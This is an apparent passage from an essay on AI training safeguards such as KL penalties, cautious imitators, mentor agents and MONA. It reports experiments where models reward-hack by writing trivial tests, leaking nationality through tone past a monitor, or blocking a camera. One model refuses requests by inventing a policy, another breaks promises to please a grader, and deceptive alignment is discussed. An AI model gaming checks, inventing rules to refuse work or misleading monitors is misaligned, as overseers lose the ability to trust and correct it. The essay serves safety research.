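Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of divergence penalties in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge model and used a stronger model to check the results. The stronger model's scores showed similar reward hacking with no penalty and with each of four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. This fits the argument, but the experiment penalized each nat of divergence instead of setting a fixed limit, and it didn't isolate a switching cost.

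Another of their results gives some support to the idea that simple behaviour can score highly. With a different judge and no penalty, Llama learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. This single strategy scored about 90% on a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1.

The LessWrong post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that limiting changes in action probabilities makes models less likely to find bizarre solutions. One reply objects that this limit mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead to blatant reward hacking.

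Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models had a KL penalty toward a base model. Practice is now more mixed. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites proposals to drop the penalty or to update the reference model periodically. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model so far as the reference, because a penalty toward the original base model quickly made performance worse. Each time the reference model is updated, the measured divergence starts again from zero. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), removing the penalty made a trillion-parameter training run collapse. The penalty can help keep training stable even if it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

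### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure divergence from a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers many models of the person and weights them by how well they have predicted the person so far. It chooses each action as follows:

1. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
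2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
3. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the person to choose.

For example, if one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator picks A 60% of the time, picks B 10% of the time and asks 30% of the time.

If α is small enough, the correct model of the person very probably stays among those kept. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Any finite limit therefore rules out actions the person would never take.

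In a simulated example, the imitator took over from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It considered about half a million models, including the correct one. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the cases that needed a recommendation. No client left.

The exact method takes far too much computation for realistic sets of models. Several trained networks could stand in for the kept models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the networks might miss the same possibility. The method also needs someone available to answer its questions. The theory guarantees that the probability of asking shrinks, but allows it to be as high as 1/√t at step t. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 questions in the first million steps, and they would continue indefinitely.

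The method may also prevent useful actions that no person would think of, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges that its approach could limit superhuman performance. A reader replying to a LessWrong post about the paper points out that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps toward it are unfamiliar.

A newer proposal needs no limit on divergence. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that normally maximizes reward but believes a very large loss is possible. After a long period of high rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent's expected reward falls below a threshold, and also at random times so that the agent can learn. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as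 its best mentor, and that its reward-maximizing part never causes a sufficiently simple new kind of event before a mentor does.

This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and it can need a lot of help from its mentor. If each step of delay makes a reward count 1% less, then under the schedule in the main theorem, the mentor would still be acting about 70% of the time after a million steps.

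## Does scoring only the next step limit long-term optimization by agents?

Scoring only the next step removes one source of long-term optimization, because no early action gets credit for a later reward. It doesn't remove planning that the model already does, and it stops working if the step score is calculated from later results.

The unit that a tilt acts on and how far ahead its score looks are separate choices. They combine in four ways, shown here for a customer-service agent:

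| Tilt acts on | Each score covers one step | The score covers the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Pick each reply by how polite it is | Pick each reply by the predicted chance that the case ends well |
| The whole run | Pick among complete conversations by the total politeness of the replies | Pick among complete conversations by whether the case ended well |

Only the top-left combination is myopic. In the bottom-left combination, each score covers a single reply, but an early reply that moves the customer to an easier topic gets credit for the polite replies that follow.

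In the top-right combination, each choice the agent makes optimizes the whole conversation. The agent can easily look myopic because it chooses one reply at a time. In the A/B example, weighting each token by its tilted value reproduced the whole-sequence tilt exactly.

### Why myopic scoring should help

Suppose an agent can cheat in two steps, first tampering with a camera, which earns nothing by itself, and then collecting a reward that the camera would have prevented. The base model tampers 1% of the time and, after tampering, collects the reward 10% of the time.

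A whole-run tilt that multiplies the weight of a completed cheat by 10,000 makes the agent cheat 91% of the time. A myopic tilt of the same strength makes the second step almost certain once the agent has tampered, but it doesn't make tampering more likely. The cheating rate therefore stays just below 1%, and even a stronger myopic tilt can't raise it above 1%.

This limit applies to a single chance to tamper. If the agent has a hundred separate chances and a 1% probability of tampering at each, it tampers at some point 63% of the time and then almost always cheats. Myopic scoring therefore protects best against plans whose first step the base model rarely takes by accident.

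### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards

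MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the approval, a supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The supervisor estimates this without seeing what the action led to. The agent still completes whole runs during training, but the software then splits each run into single steps and credits each step with only its own reward and approval. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the supervisor.

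An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that under ordinary reinforcement learning, each action comes with an incentive to control every later state and reward, while under MONA the incentive covers only the state that the action produces and the action's reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the supervisor about its current action.

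The experiments used three environments, and both methods received the same supervision in each.

**Writing tests and code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. MONA's agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This result held over ten training runs of each method.

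**Loan applications.** The same model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With rewards of 1 and −1, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4, which is roughly what MONA's agent scored. The ordinary agent scored higher by describing applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone, which the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's didn't.

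In Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the run when it detects a box falling in. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With accurate approval, the agent that optimized one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that optimized further ahead learned to block the camera.

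These results are good evidence for the mechanism, since the methods differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier actions. The agents trained with each method tried the test-writing cheat during training, so a failure to discover it doesn't explain why MONA's agent avoided it. But the two language-model tasks are only two steps long, and the longer task is a toy problem. A fourth environment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

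MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could look at its tests and write code that returns each expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for a supervisor to judge accurately.

### A base model that already plans

Next-token prediction is a myopic objective, but models trained on it can write coherent paragraphs. A model that imitates people who plan can also carry out plans, even if it is never rewarded for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 post *Arguments against myopic training*, which questions the value of myopic training because a model may learn to optimize within its own context. They accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model with a strong "character" from other training may still pursue reward hacks without that incentive.

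Steering during generation has the same limitation. A tilt doesn't change the relative odds of actions with equal scores. If a supervisor scores the first move of a harmful plan as neutral, that move stays as likely relative to other neutral moves as it was under the base model.

A model with a goal beyond the current step might also behave well at every review to protect that goal. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called the extreme case deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves perfectly during training and very differently after deployment. A model that cared only about its current step would have no such goal to protect, which is a strong argument for myopic models. But training on one step at a time doesn't guarantee a myopic model, because one that plans ahead can earn the same scores.

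Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that a language model already does some of the reasoning that long-term optimization requires. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without being prompted to, that an action it took now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. The test environments didn't mention training. In the examples, the model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting matched its developer's intentions. The transcripts show that a model can consider effects beyond the current run, but not that it will use this ability against its developer.

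Myopic training can remove an existing multi-step habit. Farquhar and colleagues started one Camera Dropbox agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA taught it to push in a single box instead. The approval here came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so it favoured better actions over blocking the camera. A real supervisor who didn't recognize the first step as part of a hack might not discourage it. The test also used a small network with one habit, which is much easier to change than a general goal.

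### Reward-seeking learned on long tasks

Earlier reinforcement learning on long tasks might also teach a model to care about reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, which for an agent can span many steps. If a developer then switches to scoring single steps, the model may keep the longer horizon it learned.

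In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on beliefs about what their grader rewards. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

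Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users and developers, on average across 14 tests of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

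The effect may not be general. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models probably differ in how much reinforcement learning they received and on what tasks.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, which may explain the difference. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

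None of this measures how far ahead a model plans. A model that breaks a promise to please its grader may be thinking only about the current task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so separate instances generally don't share a goal. This makes such models easier to defend against than ones with shared long-term goals, though according to the essay, vastly superhuman versions would probably still pose an enormous risk.

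Myopic scoring would therefore help with some reward-seekers and not others. A model that cares only about its next score has no reason to prepare a hack several steps ahead, but it still has a reason to tell each step's supervisor whatever earns approval, the kind of cheating that MONA does not prevent.

### Approval that predicts outcomes

MONA needs a supervisor with foresight, but the closer the approval gets to a prediction of the measured reward, the closer the method gets to ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

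| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The supervisor imagines finishing the task personally | Excludes plans the supervisor couldn't carry out |
| The supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes actions whose use the supervisor can't see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | May reward a hack that the predictors notice and the supervisor doesn't |
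| The supervisor finishes the task, usually in a simulation, and uses the result | The agent can nudge the supervisor into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| The agent finishes the real task | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the second source. With the third, traders in a market on loan decisions might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The supervisor would then approve the summary without knowing why it scored well.

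A theorem in the same paper shows that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA's agent is itself optimal over the whole run. Farquhar and colleagues present this as evidence that myopic training can be competitive. It also means that if the reward is flawed, approval that forecasts it perfectly brings back the reward hack. In Camera Dropbox, approval calculated from the highest-scoring policy would train the agent to block the camera. The experiment avoided this by calculating approval from a policy that did what the designers wanted. Good approval depends on predicting what the supervisor would want, and forecasting the measured reward more accurately doesn't provide that.

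### Step scores fitted to final success

Many process reward models get their training labels by sampling completions from a partial solution and counting how many succeed. The critics in the previous sections that chose actions for software agents also learned to predict final success. Such scores reward any step that tends to come before a high final score, including the first step of a hack, even though they are assigned one step at a time.

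Farquhar and colleagues tested a score closely related to these on the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The hack returned even though the agent was still training on one step at a time. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen copy's decisions varied with the tone.

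A frozen scorer does limit the agent somewhat, because the agent can use only hacks that the frozen model will complete without having learned to cooperate. In the original loan experiment, an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning first found a hack of this kind, then a more effective one that relied on learning to read its own hints.

Developers can remove this limit by repeatedly updating the scorer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the approval is the true long-run value of some existing policy, MONA's agent does at least as well as that policy. If a developer then fits a new scorer to the improved agent and repeats the process, the result is policy iteration, a standard algorithm that finds the best long-term policy in small environments with exact scores.

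### Choosing agents by their results

Developers may also train several agents myopically and keep the one that achieves the most over long runs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) provides terms for this problem. It calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn that behaviour, and pursued if the learner actually does it.

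A system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks could improve its future scores by driving away users who are hard to predict. A myopic learner gets no credit for having more predictable users tomorrow, so this incentive is present but hidden. If a developer runs twenty versions for a month and keeps the most accurate, a version that happened to drive those users away has an advantage. The paper demonstrates the general effect, that an outer loop of learning can reveal an incentive the inner learner didn't respond to.

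A single round of such selection is weak compared with training. Picking the best of twenty agents makes any disposition at most twenty times as common, so one found in 1 in 1,000 agents would be found in at most 2% of winners. Over three generations, each starting from the last winner, the factor could reach 8,000, and the limit would no longer offer any protection. Developers could reduce the pressure by comparing agents on supervisors' approval instead of final results, but they would have to ignore the results that customers care about most.

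The same paper warns that an agent's failure to pursue an incentive doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden, because the agent may be too small, need more training, or have missed it by chance. Good behavior from a weak myopic agent is therefore limited evidence of how a more capable one would behave.

### The price of limited foresight

A myopically scored agent does badly when a necessary early step looks useless or harmful to its supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so a supervisor would probably have discouraged it. The problem is worse when the supervisor sees no value in several necessary steps. If a task needs three such steps and the base model takes each one 10% of the time, a myopically tilted agent will complete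 all three in only 1 run in 1,000, however strong the tilt is.

Scoring only the next step does little to limit an agent when the supervisor can recognize progress, as in a software task where each change has a clear purpose. People can often judge a plan they couldn't have invented, so MONA's agent can outperform its supervisor. Approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the test-writing task, it didn't account for how much of the problem the tests covered, but the resulting code still improved throughout training.

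In Camera Dropbox, when noisier approval made foresight worse, agents needed to optimize over more steps to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. Agents also needed a longer horizon when they got no approval at all. But optimizing over more steps brought them closer to discovering the hack. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer who doesn't know what hacks exist can't calculate a safe horizon in advance.

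A longer horizon doesn't always raise reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), the only direct follow-up with a learned supervisor, suggests that foresight is the main difficulty. It reproduced the gridworld and replaced the exact approval with approval from a trained model. According to its abstract, the best calibrated version never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for exact approval. These were small pilot runs, so better training might close much of the gap. But an agent that rarely completes the task is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since it may lack the skill to hack.

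More thorough supervision could help. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain each action before the supervisor judges it, or asking a research team to judge it. But explanations give a persuasive agent more opportunity to mislead the supervisor within a single step. Research teams are too slow to supervise an agent while it works, but they could label actions for later training.

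Foresight is easier to get from stronger AI models. In the terminal tests described earlier, agents succeeded more often when a stronger model chose among their proposed commands. That model hadn't seen what the commands would do, so it was using roughly the kind of foresight that MONA needs. But a stronger model may have learned its foresight through reinforcement learning on final results, and it could then approve the first step of a hack that no person would recognize.

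Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected MONA to become worthwhile once agents could hide their hacks. The loan experiment suggests that this could happen early in one area, since a small model learned to get past a monitor using tone alone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who use a monitor's verdict as a training reward shouldn't optimize over the whole run unless they can tolerate hidden reasoning.
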